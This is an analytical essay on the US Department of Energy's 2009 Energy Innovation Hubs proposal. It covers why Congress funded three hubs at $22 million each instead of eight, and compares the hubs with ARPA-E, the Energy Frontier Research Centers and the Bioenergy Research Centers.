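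According to the official's chart, which AIP published on 20 July, a hub would have "ideally a central location" because it was important to co-locate the "intellectual leadership". This suggests that the leading scientists should share a site, but not that everyone else must join them. According to a companion chart, hubs and EFRCs would both be self-assembled, multi-institutional teams under one lead institution. Many of an EFRC's investigators would also be based at its lead institution, so the difference in location between the two programmes seemed to be one of degree.

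The House committee complained that the offices that would run the hubs could not agree on whether each hub would have a physical location or be "a virtual collection of researchers". The July paper referred to one building, but its main text said that the team would work "largely under one roof", which left room for exceptions.

The Bioenergy Research Centers did not provide a clear precedent. The Joint BioEnergy Institute, led by Chu's old laboratory at Berkeley, brought researchers from several institutions into one building, while the centre led by Oak Ridge spread its work across many institutions. Chu's slides for the budget's release linked to both centres' websites.

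The Berkeley example shows that a team from several institutions can work in one place if the partners send their people there, so Chu could ask for both a multi-institutional team and a single building without contradicting himself. The word "ideally" was a problem, because if the department only preferred a single site, applicants would be tempted to let their best people stay where they were. Moving people is expensive and disruptive, and a professor with students and a laboratory at one university has good reasons not to spend five years at another.

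Chu was asking for eight teams, each with one problem and one lead institution, and with most of its people in the same place if possible. Each hub would be a temporary award to an existing organization, which would house it in an existing building. "Eight single-site laboratories" is a fair summary of what Chu wanted, but it makes the plan sound more definite than it was, and the hubs more like new institutions than they would have been.

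### A larger network

Brookings published a rival design, a network of several dozen regional institutes, three months before Chu's request. One of the largest institutes could have cost as much as all eight of Chu's hubs would after their first year. In *Energy Discovery-Innovation Institutes*, Duderstadt, Was and colleagues (2009) wanted the federal government eventually to spend about $6 billion a year on the network, 30 times as much as on the hubs and more than the Office of Science's total budget. States, universities, companies and investors would also contribute.

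Under the plan, the government would open about five institutes a year for five to ten years and treat the first ones as prototypes. Each might have to compete again for its funding after 12 to 15 years, so it would likely last much longer than a hub's first term.

Duderstadt and colleagues argued that the country spent far too little on energy research. They estimated federal spending, outside defence, at $2.37 billion in 2009, compared with $10.5 billion in the peak years of 1978 and 1979. They wanted $20–30 billion, about a quarter of it for the institutes. They said companies would not fill the gap because energy was usually too cheap to reward investment in alternatives, and because competitors captured much of the benefit of any one firm's inventions.

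The plan also treated laboratory science as only part of the problem. New energy technologies need trained workers, suitable regulations and willing customers, so the institutes would teach and would employ lawyers, social scientists and business specialists. The National Academy of Engineering had developed the general idea for such institutes in 2005. The historical model was the network of agricultural experiment stations that Congress began to fund in 1887. These stations, attached to state universities, developed better farming methods and helped farmers adopt them. Each energy institute would similarly work on the needs of its own region, and would ideally attract start-up companies to the area.

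The 2009 plan argued against relying on the existing laboratories, partly because of how the department organized its research. Its offices mostly dealt with one fuel each, competed with one another and tended to chase an "energy technology of the year", so nobody looked at the energy system as a whole. According to the plan, the laboratories had also inherited a closed culture from their nuclear weapons work, and were too far from the market and too attached to their current projects. They lacked the staff to study markets or public policy, and training students was mainly the universities' job.

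For these reasons, Duderstadt and colleagues wanted even the institutes run by national laboratories to be "outside the fence", free of the laboratories' security rules and overheads. They also doubted that the Department of Energy should be in charge. They preferred a programme shared among several agencies, and suggested that the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, might run the competition. If the department was put in charge, they wanted it to appoint a new senior official and exempt the institutes from many of its contracting procedures.

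In the full report, James Duderstadt and colleagues assumed that most of the new research money would still go to federal laboratories and company research centres, but they objected to spending all of it there. Their account of the laboratories should be read with some caution, because universities would run institutes receiving $4 billion of the $6 billion. Duderstadt was a former president of the University of Michigan, and two other university presidents had chaired the working group. However, Chu, who had run one of the laboratories, also complained about the gap between the department's science and its use.

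Both plans used "hub" for nearly opposite things. In the Brookings plan, a hub was the centre of a network, with "spokes" to smaller groups on other campuses, and some institutes could be entirely virtual. Chu's hub was a place where people would gather. His design suits a problem that chemists, physicists and engineers could solve if they talked every day, while the Brookings design makes more sense if the main obstacle is that researchers have too little contact with companies, regulators and customers.

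The Brookings plan had a political advantage, since dozens of regional institutes would have given many more members of Congress an institute to defend. But it was also much harder to pass, both because of its price and because it would have paid several agencies directly. As the plan acknowledged, that would require money from several appropriations subcommittees, whereas Chu needed only one in each chamber.

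### Five conditions for success

Two analyses from 2009 supported the hubs with conditions. In one of them, *DOE FY 2010 Budget Request and Recovery Act Funding for Energy Research*, Anadon, Gallagher and Bunn (2009) thought that well-designed hubs could break down barriers between disciplines and bring basic and applied research closer together. They expected the solar hub in particular to turn scientific discoveries into technology faster. But they wanted the hubs to be part of a wider strategy that began with a substantial price on carbon emissions, which would give companies a reason to buy what the researchers invented.

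Laura Diaz Anadon took up the subject again that autumn with Venkatesh Narayanamurti and Ambuj Sagar, in the Issues in Science and Technology essay on managing public energy research. Narayanamurti had spent almost two decades at Bell Labs and then managed research at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, so he knew both kinds of institution from the inside. The three authors argued that debates about energy research had concentrated on budgets and neglected management. Drawing on the history of corporate and national laboratories, they listed five things that a successful institution needs:

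- a clearly defined mission
- leaders who are excellent scientists as well as good managers
- a culture that encourages both competition and collaboration
- a structure that gives managers independence but holds them accountable
- stable and predictable funding

They wrote that if the hubs followed these principles, they could fill an important gap. They did not assess the hubs against each principle, but the July paper allows a rough comparison. The plan did well on leadership, because it called for outstanding scientists who could recruit others, follow the work from day to day and move money quickly. It was uneven on mission, because a topic such as grid materials covers many possible goals, and each hub would have had to choose a more specific one.

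On culture, the essay recommended trying several approaches to an important problem at once, especially early on, because this raises the chance that one will work and may even save time. A hub with about 100 people could perhaps pursue a few approaches properly, but its managers would be under pressure to choose one before the five-year review. The essay also advised managers to "insulate but not isolate" researchers, giving them freedom to explore while reminding them of the practical questions behind the work. This might be easier in a single building, where a manager can keep in touch with a project by walking down the corridor instead of asking for reports.

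The 2009 plan proposed a block sum that managers could move between projects for a couple of years without going back to Congress. A five-year award to a single lead institution came close to this, as long as Congress appropriated the money each year.

The plan was weakest on structure. Narayanamurti, Anadon and Sagar thought the director of an energy research institution should have regular access to the Secretary, who could help overcome bureaucratic obstacles. ARPA-E's director had that access by law. A hub's director would deal first with whichever of the five offices was funding the hub, and those offices had already given Congress conflicting accounts of what a hub was.

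## Why did Congress fund three hubs instead of eight?

Congress gave Chu $66 million of the $280 million he had requested for 2010, enough to start three hubs at $22 million each. The House Appropriations Committee objected mainly that the hubs overlapped with other programmes and that the department had not planned them properly. Both complaints were fair, but neither explains why Congress picked these three. The spending figures suggest that Congress also limited the funding because it wanted to keep older programmes, such as hydrogen research, that the administration had planned to cut.

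### From the hearings to the final law

Chu testified to the Senate's energy and water subcommittee on 19 May 2009. Its chairman, Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, spoke favourably of the hubs, according to AIP's *Energy Secretary Chu Testifies Before Senate Appropriators* (2009). But he objected to the request's plan to end most research on hydrogen as a vehicle fuel, which he said would eliminate 500 jobs in universities, national laboratories and industry. Chu replied that hydrogen was hard to store compactly in a car, that it came from natural gas, and that there was no network to supply it. Dorgan said his subcommittee would do everything it could to continue the research.

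The House hearing followed on 3 June. The subcommittee's chairman had stepped back from the bill because of a grand jury investigation, leaving his vice chair, Arizona Democrat Ed Pastor, in charge of it for the first time. Pastor welcomed Chu's enthusiasm but said the subcommittee would not "rubberstamp" the request. The senior Republican, Rodney Frelinghuysen of New Jersey, saw "clear philosophical differences" between the administration's priorities and those that both parties on the committee had long supported, AIP reported.

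On 8 July the full House committee voted to fund one hub. It offered the whole $35 million Chu had wanted for a hub's first year and let him choose any of the eight topics. In return, it wanted a report within 60 days of the bill becoming law on how the department would select a site and measure progress, and a second report by 1 April 2010 on the hub's progress. The committee would reconsider the other hubs once the department had dealt with its concerns and the first hub was making progress. The House passed the bill on 17 July. According to AIP, Pastor told members that the hubs were "a work in progress" and that the idea would grow.

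The Senate committee approved its own bill on 9 July. It refused money for four hubs: solar electricity, the grid, carbon capture and extreme materials. It supported the Modeling and Simulation hub for nuclear power, and said the department could use $44 million for two more, Fuels from Sunlight and Energy Efficient Building Systems, if the department found another way to pay for a project at one of its facilities.

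The Senate Appropriations Committee's position on the remaining hub, for batteries, was unclear. Its chapter on science did not mention either of the hubs that Chu had requested there, for batteries and for fuels from sunlight, and the committee set the budget of the programme that would have run them $32 million below the request. The Congressional Research Service counted five hubs in the Senate bill, which cannot be right if the committee had refused four of the eight. The Research Service apparently took the committee's silence about the two science hubs as approval, and then counted Fuels from Sunlight again as part of the $44 million.

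The Senate committee seems to have been confused too. It refused to fund an "Equipment Standards and Analysis Hub", which was not one of the eight.

The department did not issue its fuller paper until 22 July, after the House had voted. On 27 July the White House budget office told the Senate that the administration "strongly opposes reductions in funding for the Energy Innovation Hubs". But in the same statement it supported passage of the bill, and it listed the hubs among several "additional views", alongside complaints about an education programme and the Office of Science's budget. The White House was evidently not going to oppose the bill over the hubs. The Senate passed its version on 29 July.

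House and Senate negotiators reported their compromise on 30 September. AIP's *FY 2010 DOE Office of Science Appropriations Bill* (2009) lists the three hubs they funded. The table compares this result with the Senate committee's position in July.

| Hub | Senate committee, 9 July | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling and Simulation | Support, with no figure given | $22 million |
| Fuels from Sunlight | $22 million, if the department could free the money | $22 million |
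| Energy Efficient Building Systems Design | $22 million, if the department could free the money | $22 million |
| Batteries and Energy Storage | No comment | Nothing |
| Solar Electricity | No money | Nothing |
| Carbon Capture and Storage | No money | Nothing |
| Grid Materials, Devices, and Systems | No money | Nothing |
| Extreme Materials | No money | Nothing |

The Senate committee had backed these three hubs almost two weeks before the department published its paper. The paper and the White House's objection may have helped persuade the House negotiators to accept three hubs instead of one, but they did not add any hubs to the Senate's list.

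### How $35 million became $22 million

The figure of $22 million per hub came from splitting $44 million between two hubs. The Facilities and Infrastructure budget line of the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy mainly paid for buildings and equipment at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. The department had requested $63 million for it in 2010, including $44 million for one project. The Recovery Act had already provided at least $87 million for the same budget line. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee suggested using Recovery Act money for facilities projects and spending the $44 million on two hubs.

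The negotiators seem to have accepted this idea. They put Fuels from Sunlight and the buildings hub under the same office, at $22 million each, and left the facilities line at $63 million. They gave no hub money to the office's building technologies programme, where the department had originally requested the buildings hub. The money for both hubs therefore very likely came from the facilities line. The Modeling and Simulation hub received $22 million from the nuclear office's budget for advanced reactors, where Chu had asked for it.

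This arrangement took Fuels from Sunlight away from the scientists who had been expected to manage it. An applied research office would fund it instead, although it probably depended on basic chemistry more than any other hub did. The House had wanted to put its single hub in the Office of Science, but in the end Congress provided "no funds for an Energy Innovation Hub within the Office of Science".

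The $22 million was less than the $25 million the department expected a hub to spend in an ordinary year, and it left nothing extra for renovation and equipment. The department still had to hold a competition for each hub, and no winner could start work until well into the fiscal year, which made the shortfall less serious. But the department did not make up the difference later, so its five-year offer to each hub was $13 million less than in Chu's plan, according to the announcement reproduced in Advanced Biofuels USA's *Department of Energy to Invest $366M in Energy Innovation Hubs*.

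The $22 million figure began as half of a facilities budget but soon became the normal amount for starting a hub. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed it again the following year when it considered a battery hub.

### The reasons the committees gave in 2009

The House committee explained its decision at length, while the Senate committee said very little. Neither gave a specific reason for refusing to fund the solar, grid or carbon capture hubs.

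The House committee's first concern was that the hubs would overlap with the Bioenergy Research Centers, the EFRCs and ARPA-E, all of them recent programmes. The committee said all four programmes aimed at "transformative" technology through "high-risk, high-reward" research, and differed mainly in size, details and the balance of basic and applied work. Its best example was the battery hub, because more than ten of the 46 EFRCs already worked largely or entirely on energy storage. Physics Today noted that one of these was at Argonne, the would-be host of the battery hub.

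The department replied that hubs and EFRCs had different purposes. In the comparison AIP published, an official wrote that an EFRC would produce knowledge for others to use, while a hub would also produce new materials, components or systems. Reviewers deciding whether to renew a hub would consider its effect on technology as well as its scientific results. The distinction is reasonable, since one large team trying to build a better battery works differently from ten small groups studying different aspects of battery chemistry. But the official's second chart listed six things the two programmes had in common, which is unlikely to have helped the department's case.

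Overlap is a good explanation for why Congress did not fund the battery hub, but it does not explain all of Congress's choices. At least two EFRCs, led by Arizona State University and the University of North Carolina, worked on making fuels from sunlight, and Congress still funded a hub for that research.

The committee was also concerned about planning. The offices that would run the hubs disagreed about whether a hub needed a physical location and gave inconsistent answers about how they would choose sites, hire staff and measure progress. The department's changing statements about location support the complaint.

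The House committee had other reasons to be wary of the department's management. In its report on the bill, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2010* (2009), the House Appropriations Committee complained that the department had ignored an instruction from the previous year to merge two cost-estimating groups. It was also "increasingly concerned" about the information it received from the department's chief financial officer. The committee said, in discussing cost estimates, that it generally opposed creating a new office to solve a problem with existing ones, an objection it could easily have made to the hubs as well.

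Poor planning would justify delaying all eight hubs, or trying one first, as the House proposed. But it cannot explain why the final law included a hub for buildings and none for solar electricity, since the department had planned both equally badly. The House committee left the choice of topic to Chu, but it also asked how the department would consult industry and scientists about future topics, which suggests that it was uneasy about how he had picked the original eight.

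The Senate committee gave a reason for refusing only one of the hubs, which would have studied extreme materials. The department had cancelled an upgrade to the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, a particle accelerator in New Mexico that scientists can use to study materials. The committee said it could not support a new hub because the upgrade was "the best existing opportunity" for research on extreme materials.

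The objection was sensible, though it may also have reflected loyalty to an established laboratory. A hub that studied how materials withstand radiation would need places to test them, and the department was proposing to pay for the researchers after cancelling work on a suitable accelerator. The best answer might have been to fund both the hub and the accelerator, since neither could replace the other.

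There is little sign that loyalty to existing sites kept Congress from funding the other five hubs. The national laboratories could have gained from hosting them. The House tried to add $23 million to the request for the Office of Science's large shared instruments, all of it for two neutron sources at Oak Ridge, but the final law funded both at the amounts the department had requested.

### What Congress paid for instead

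A shortage of money does not seem to explain why Congress funded only three hubs. The final bill provided slightly more than the year before, but $929 million less than the President had requested. Pastor explained most of this gap in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2009), the official account of debates. The administration had proposed changes to a programme that guarantees loans for energy projects, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost $1.5 billion, and Congress did not adopt them. Apart from that item, Congress provided $571 million more than the President had requested, about twice the cost of all eight hubs.

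Much of the extra money went to work already under way. The table shows Congressional Research Service figures in millions of dollars, excluding Recovery Act funding.

| Programme | 2009 | 2010 request | 2010 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers, civil works | 5,402 | 5,125 | 5,445 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 169 | 68 | 174 |
| Next Generation Nuclear Plant | 169 | Not mentioned | 169 |
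| Nuclear Power 2010 | 178 | 20 | 105 |
| Energy Innovation Hubs | 0 | 280 | 66 |
| RE-ENERGYSE (energy education) | 0 | 115 | 0 |

Hydrogen is the clearest case. Dorgan had promised to protect it, and the Senate voted for $190 million. House members added only $40 million for hydrogen to the vehicle research budget, writing that they wanted to support "all viable options" for replacing petrol. Congress finally provided $174 million, which was $106 million more than Chu had requested. That increase equaled about half of the hub funding he requested but didn't get.

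The same thing happened in the nuclear budget. In 2005, Congress had authorized the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a demonstration reactor that would run at very high temperatures and might produce hydrogen as well as electricity. The administration requested money for research on some of the same technology but not for the project itself. The House responded by reserving at least $245 million for the reactor, and it refused to fund the Modeling and Simulation hub from the same part of the budget. The final law gave the reactor the same amount as in 2009 and gave the hub $22 million. Congress also funded Nuclear Power 2010, which helped companies design and license new reactors, for one last year at five times the requested amount.

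When the subcommittees had to choose, they tended to restore programmes the administration had cut before they funded the new ones it wanted. Existing programmes had staff who would lose their jobs and legislators who had supported them for years. No one in these debates said that they were cutting the hubs to pay for hydrogen or reactors, and Dorgan, who did most to save hydrogen research, also liked the hubs.

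The hubs did better than Chu's other big new programme, RE-ENERGYSE, which would have trained scientists and engineers for careers in energy at a cost of $115 million. The House offered $7.5 million, the Senate offered nothing, and the final law left it out. Congress was generally reluctant to start new programmes, and the hubs were a partial exception.

Water projects also competed with the hubs for money, less directly but on a larger scale. The President's request would have cut the Army Corps of Engineers by $277 million from its regular 2009 budget, almost the same amount Chu wanted for the hubs. The House committee called the request the best in the Corps's history, since earlier presidents had asked for less, but still thought it inadequate. It proposed adding $416 million, enough to fund all eight hubs with $136 million left over.

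But the negotiators gave $66 million to three new research centres while refusing most of the $14 million sought for a water project already under construction. Zach Wamp, a Tennessee Republican whose district included Oak Ridge, wanted the $14 million to continue replacing the Chickamauga Lock, which he warned would have to close. The fund that helps to build such locks was running out of money. The House had included the full amount, but Pastor found "very little support" for it among senators, and the final bill gave the lock $1 million. A last attempt to restore the money failed by 10 votes to 8.

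The Recovery Act made it harder to argue that energy research needed more money. The Department of Energy's budget table showed $33.6 billion in extra funding for its energy programmes in 2009, compared with a regular request of $10.4 billion for 2010. In May, Robert Bennett of Utah, the senior Republican on Dorgan's subcommittee, doubted that the Office of Science could spend its share promptly, saying it "can only shovel so much money out the door". Chu told senators that month that he hoped to commit 70% of the stimulus money by early September, but two weeks later he gave House members a target of 50%. In October, Frelinghuysen was still worried that the department would have "a difficult time spending and accounting for" it all.

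However, neither committee cited the stimulus as a reason for refusing a hub. The House did cite it when it gave ARPA-E no money for 2010, and could have done the same with the hubs if the stimulus had been its main concern. The stimulus also helped Chu, because the Senate's plan for two of the hubs relied on Recovery Act money for facilities.

### What members said in March 2010

The House subcommittee returned to the subject on 18 March 2010, when the department was asking for a fourth hub, on batteries. The witnesses included Steven Koonin, a physicist and former chief scientist of BP who was now Chu's under secretary for science. AIP's *House Appropriators Question DOE’s Energy R&D Programs* (2010) describes the hearing as friendly, but Pastor still worried that the hubs, the EFRCs and ARPA-E might be "redundant", and said the differences between them had been "very unclear up to this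 point". Koonin answered that the department could "see a need for each one of them". Pastor said his subcommittee supported the request, but "obviously we need to make choices".

Pastor's concern about overlap went back at least to July 2009, when he presided over the House bill that raised it. The department's explanations since then had not satisfied him.

Other explanations appear only in the record of this hearing. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, brought up the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration plan to develop ways to recycle spent nuclear fuel. The department had since moved away from it, and Simpson told the witnesses "that's why you see reluctance" about funding the original eight hubs. Pastor also complained of shifting priorities, citing hydrogen and Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste site in Nevada that the Obama administration had decided to abandon.

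Simpson had a point, because a hub would need steady support for at least five years, and probably through a change of president. If each administration dropped its predecessor's projects, Congress might reasonably doubt that new ones would last. Frelinghuysen had raised a similar worry at the June 2009 hearing, and the budget shows that Congress saved several programmes the new administration had tried to end.

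Still, Simpson's explanation is weaker evidence than the House committee's own report. He was speaking months after the decision, as a member of the minority, and his state was home to the department's main nuclear energy laboratory. The committee had not mentioned shifting priorities among its concerns about the hubs. His example was also odd, because Congress itself had eliminated the partnership's funding for fiscal year 2009, before Chu presented his first budget. Simpson's explanation probably describes his own reluctance well, and perhaps that of other supporters of nuclear power, but it does not explain why Congress chose a nuclear power hub as one of the three.

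Frelinghuysen supported basic research, but when discussing the 2011 budget he said the public might ask why the government was paying for results that could be decades away while communities flooded and harbours needed dredging. He said the administration had "put us in a bind" by requesting half a billion dollars less for water projects. His remarks are not direct evidence about the 2009 decision, but research and water projects had also competed for money in the earlier bill, and the House had responded by giving the Corps far more than the President requested.

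### A Democratic Congress and a Democratic president

Democrats controlled both chambers in 2009 and led the work on both bills. They cut a Democratic president's proposal by three-quarters in his first year, so partisan opposition cannot explain the result.

The hubs were not controversial enough to divide members along party lines, as nuclear waste and water did. Frelinghuysen, speaking for the Republicans on the subcommittee, called the final agreement "reasonable and balanced" and voted with Pastor. His main complaint was that the President and Harry Reid of Nevada, the Democratic leader in the Senate, were blocking Yucca Mountain. In the same debate, Ken Calvert, a California Republican, attacked the Democrats over limits on pumping water to farms and towns in his state.

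The more important division was between the administration and the appropriators of both parties. Dorgan and Frelinghuysen disagreed about much else, but both defended programmes that their subcommittees had funded for years. The president's allies in Congress had their own constituents and favourite projects, and they had been writing this bill long before Chu arrived.

Sharing a party may still have helped Chu. Pastor praised the hubs even as he cut them, and called the final amount "a prudent level of funding". A hostile majority could have used the House committee's criticisms to justify giving the hubs nothing.

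### Was it right to start small?

The committees had a good case for caution. No one had run an Energy Innovation Hub before, and eight of them could cost more than $2 billion over ten years. The department would have had to organize eight competitions at once, through five offices that disagreed about what they were looking for, while distributing the largest sum of extra money it had ever received. Starting with fewer hubs would let the department correct any bad rules about location or patents in the first agreement before it signed seven more. Once funded, each hub would also have its own staff and supporters, and the 2010 budget had just shown how hard such programmes are to close.

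The administration replied that the country needed all eight, since Chu had chosen each topic as a critical problem. The hubs did not depend on one another, so progress at one would not make up for a delay to another. Congress would learn very little from a successful solar fuels hub about whether a battery hub could succeed, and in the meantime nobody would be running a large, coordinated effort on batteries.

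The House's plan to learn from a single hub also left too little time to test Chu's main idea, that putting scientists from different fields in one building would lead to better research. The House wanted a progress report by 1 April 2010, which turned out to be only five months after the bill became law. That was enough time for a useful test of the department's management, such as whether it could write clear rules and run a fair competition. But judging the research would take years, so the other hubs would have had to wait much longer than the House implied.

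The final compromise solved some of these problems. Three hubs would give Congress more to compare than one, and the department would need to coordinate two offices instead of five. But the negotiators spread $66 million thinly across the three hubs. The same money could have started two hubs at $33 million each, close to what Chu had said a hub would need in its first year.

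## How did other new energy research programmes get started?

The hubs were the fourth new energy research programme the Department of Energy had tried to start since 2006. Congress initially gave them roughly as much regular funding as it gave the other three. The hubs stood out because Chu asked for much more money and the department had done much less preparation.

### ARPA-E

In October 2005 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a new energy agency modelled on DARPA. Chu was on the committee. It proposed $300 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years, according to *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a June 2009 background paper from the Congressional Research Service.

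Chu defended the idea before the House science committee in March 2006 and heard many of the objections that the hubs would later face. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called himself an "open-minded skeptic" and doubted that a shortage of new technology was the real problem in energy. Other critics said that an agency inside the department would be as cautious as the rest of it, and that it would be better to reform the existing programmes. Some witnesses feared that the money would come out of the Office of Science's budget.

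ARPA-E's supporters had almost two years to answer these objections. When Congress authorized the agency in August 2007, it settled many questions that the department would later leave open about the hubs. The President would appoint a director, who could hire 70 to 120 technical staff outside the civil service rules but had to avoid duplicating the department's other work. ARPA-E would have a budget separate from the rest of the department's, and the National Academy of Sciences would review the agency after four years.

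Congress authorized $300 million for 2008 and then appropriated nothing. The Bush administration requested no money for 2009 and never nominated a director. The agency existed only in law until February 2009, when the Recovery Act gave it $400 million. The regular 2009 budget, which Congress finished a few weeks later, added $15 million.

The stimulus therefore supplied 96% of ARPA-E's first money, and none of it came out of the subcommittee's yearly limit, which also had to cover dams and reactors. The authorization set out the agency's design, which mattered more for ARPA-E than it would have for the hubs, because the department can make research awards under its general powers but only Congress can exempt an agency from civil service rules. The law also let the department move quickly, and the department asked for the first proposals on 27 April, the day Obama announced ARPA-E's launch.

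Other cases also show that authorizing a programme does little by itself. The 2007 law also authorized "Discovery Science and Engineering Innovation Institutes", where researchers from several disciplines would turn basic discoveries into technology at the national laboratories. These seem much more like Chu's hubs than ARPA-E does, but they had received no funding by June 2009. The Obama administration held that existing programmes, including the Bioenergy Research Centers and the EFRCs, already filled the role. In 2002 Congress had authorized $500 million for a Department of Homeland Security agency similar to DARPA. It went without a director for about a year, and by 2008 the whole office that contained it had a budget of $33 million, while DARPA had almost $3 billion.

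The stimulus money may also have made it easier for Congress to refuse ARPA-E more. The department requested $10 million for the agency in 2010, but neither the House bill nor the Senate bill provided any. The final agreement did not mention the agency, according to AIP's FYI. ARPA-E could survive a year without new money because it had until the end of September 2010 to commit the $400 million. Chu told senators that the first call had drawn 3,700 applications and that the agency could fund only 1% of them, according to AIP's *Chu Talks Energy R&D at Senate Energy Committee* (2010).

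Some of ARPA-E's supporters had doubted that an agency meant to tolerate failure could last if it had to ask for money every year. They suggested giving it several years' funding in advance or its own source of revenue, such as oil royalties or a petrol tax. In June 2009 the House passed a climate bill that would have given ARPA-E about 1% of the country's emission permits from 2012 to 2050. The Congressional Research Service warned that all such proposals would face difficulties in Congress, and the climate bill never became law.

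### The Bioenergy Research Centers

The bioenergy centres replaced an earlier Office of Science plan to build four large biology facilities, each devoted to a technique such as protein production or molecular imaging. A National Academies panel strongly supported the research but thought the facilities would deliver results sooner and for less money if each served a purpose such as bioenergy. In March 2006 the Department of Energy cancelled the call for proposals it had issued that January for the first facility, and promised one or two bioenergy centres instead. It explained the change in *DOE Office of Science to Revise Plans for Genomics:GTL Facilities* (2006).

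That August the Secretary of Energy, Samuel Bodman, opened a competition for two centres, each to receive $25 million a year for five years. President Bush added a third in his 2008 budget request, which raised the total to $375 million. More than a dozen teams applied, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy. When Bodman named the winners on 26 June 2007, he told reporters that a panel of 32 outside scientists and other experts had reviewed the proposals (Bodman, 2007, *Bio Centers Announcement at the National Press Club*).

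Oak Ridge National Laboratory led one centre in Tennessee, the University of Wisconsin led another in Madison, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led the third in California. The three teams included 18 universities and seven national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Selects Three Centers for Advanced Bioenergy Research* (2007). The department ruled out new buildings, as it later did for the hubs, and the centres had to lease or renovate existing ones so that they could start sooner.

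The Department of Energy asked Congress to fund the three research centres but did not seek specific authorisation for them. In its 2008 budget request, *Biological and Environmental Research*, the department cited only general laws as its authority, including the Energy Policy Act of 2005. That act told the Secretary to run a programme in microbial and plant biology through competitive grants to individuals and teams, but did not mention research centres. The centres would take about $75 million a year from a life sciences budget for which the department was requesting $282 million, so Congress could treat them as part of a programme it already funded.

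The House Appropriations Committee welcomed the competition for biofuel research centres, calling it "a major progressive step" in its report on the 2008 budget. But it hoped the department would not confine its biofuel research to a few big centres. It added $30 million for research on biofuels and carbon storage, open to universities, companies and government laboratories on equal terms, so scientists outside the winning teams could also benefit.

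The department funded the centres before Congress finished the 2008 budget in late December 2007. On 1 October it announced that it had given each centre $9.97 million left over from the previous year so that research could begin immediately, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Provides $30 Million to Jump Start Bioenergy Research Centers* (2007).

By then Congress had also written the centres into law, and it wanted more of them. In August the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Biofuels Research and Development Enhancement Act* (2007) had proposed at least five, with one in each of the five districts the government uses for oil supply. The law Congress passed in December required at least seven, spread over those districts and their subdistricts, according to the United States Code's *Systems biology program* (2014). But Congress provided no money for the extra centres,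 and when the department renewed the programme more than five years later, it renewed the same three, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Five-Year Renewal of Funding for Bioenergy Research Centers* (2013).

### Chu's part in the Berkeley centre

Chu was director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when it won its centre, the Joint BioEnergy Institute. The laboratory was the lead institution, but Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer who led its biosciences division, ran the institute. It is unclear how much Chu shaped the proposal. In Berkeley Lab's *Bay Area Partnership to Host DOE Bioscience Center* (2007), he said only that the award was an honour and that he was certain the team would succeed.

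The institute looked a lot like the hubs he would propose two years later. It had six partners, all in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to bring their researchers together in a leased building central to all of them. Keasling wanted to organize it like a biotechnology start-up so that it could pursue promising results quickly. Pam Ronald, who was to lead its research on grasses, said that working in one place would allow "the daily conversations critical to scientific success".

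Berkeley's partners were close enough for people to work in one building without relocating, an advantage few hub applicants would share. Oak Ridge's partners were as far away as Colorado and New Hampshire. Chu's experience at Berkeley may have made a single building seem easier to arrange than it would be for a national team.

In March 2009 Chu cited the three bioenergy centres to the House science committee as his example of the transformational research he wanted more of. He said they had already engineered yeasts to make fuels similar to petrol and found better ways to turn grasses into sugar. He was not a neutral judge, since one of the three belonged to the laboratory he had just left. The centres had also existed for less than two years.

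### The Energy Frontier Research Centers

The EFRCs had the longest preparation. In 2001, the department's advisers on basic energy science began a study that led to workshops, and the department designed the EFRCs specifically to carry out the workshops' recommendations. Chu later drew on the same workshops for the hubs. Applicants for the EFRCs had to address at least one of the energy problems from the workshops and at least one of five broad scientific challenges, such as controlling materials at the level of electrons.

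The department announced the programme in its February 2008 budget request, and Raymond Orbach, the under secretary for science, presented it to the House subcommittee in March. The chairman, Peter Visclosky, told Orbach that he "really appreciates this initiative", according to AIP's *DOE Office of Science Initiative* (2008). In April, long before Congress had voted any money, the department invited applications. It had received about 260 by the 1 October deadline.

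The Department of Energy had expected to fund 20 to 30 Energy Frontier Research Centers. It funded 46 because the Recovery Act arrived while it was still choosing them. The regular 2009 budget provided up to $100 million a year, enough for 30 centres, and the department used $277 million of stimulus money for the other 16. Because the stimulus was a one-time sum, the department paid those 16 for all five years in advance (Department of Energy, *DOE Energy Frontier Research Centers*, 2009). This gave 16 university teams the protection from yearly budgets that ARPA-E's supporters had wanted for their agency, while the other 30 still depended on Congress each year.

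The centres had lead institutions in 22 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs)* (2009). With their partners, they reached 36 states. The main House members in the 2009 debates over the hubs all came from states with at least one centre. Pastor's Arizona and Wamp's Tennessee each had two, and Frelinghuysen's New Jersey and Simpson's Idaho each had one. In the Senate, Dorgan's North Dakota and Bennett's Utah had none.

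A wide spread of sites probably helps a programme survive more than it helps it get started. Congress approved the money in February and March 2009, and the department did not announce the winners until 27 April, so members could not have known which states would benefit. They could, however, reasonably expect a few dozen awards to reach more states than a few large ones.

Even so, not all the extra centres lasted. In a new competition in 2014, the Department of Energy chose 32 centres, 22 of them renewals, according to its *History* of the programme. The 32 centres received $400 million over four years, or $100 million a year, the same as the regular budget had provided in 2009.

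### How the hubs compare

The table sets the four programmes side by side.

| | Bioenergy Research Centers | EFRCs | ARPA-E | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | General law on biology research | None specific | Its own law, 2007 | None specific |
| First money | Leftover 2007 funds, then the regular budget | Regular budget and Recovery Act | Almost all Recovery Act | Regular budget |
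| Places that benefit | 3 lead sites, with partners elsewhere | Lead institutions in 22 states and DC | Unknown in advance, open to the whole country | 8 sites requested, 3 funded |
| Size of award | $25 million a year | $2–5 million a year | Mostly $2–5 million in total | $25 million a year planned |
| Could a reviewer say what was new? | Yes: large centres for one problem, in place of planned facilities | Yes: bigger teams than ordinary grants allowed | Disputed, but the law set out its methods | With difficulty, since three similar programmes already existed |

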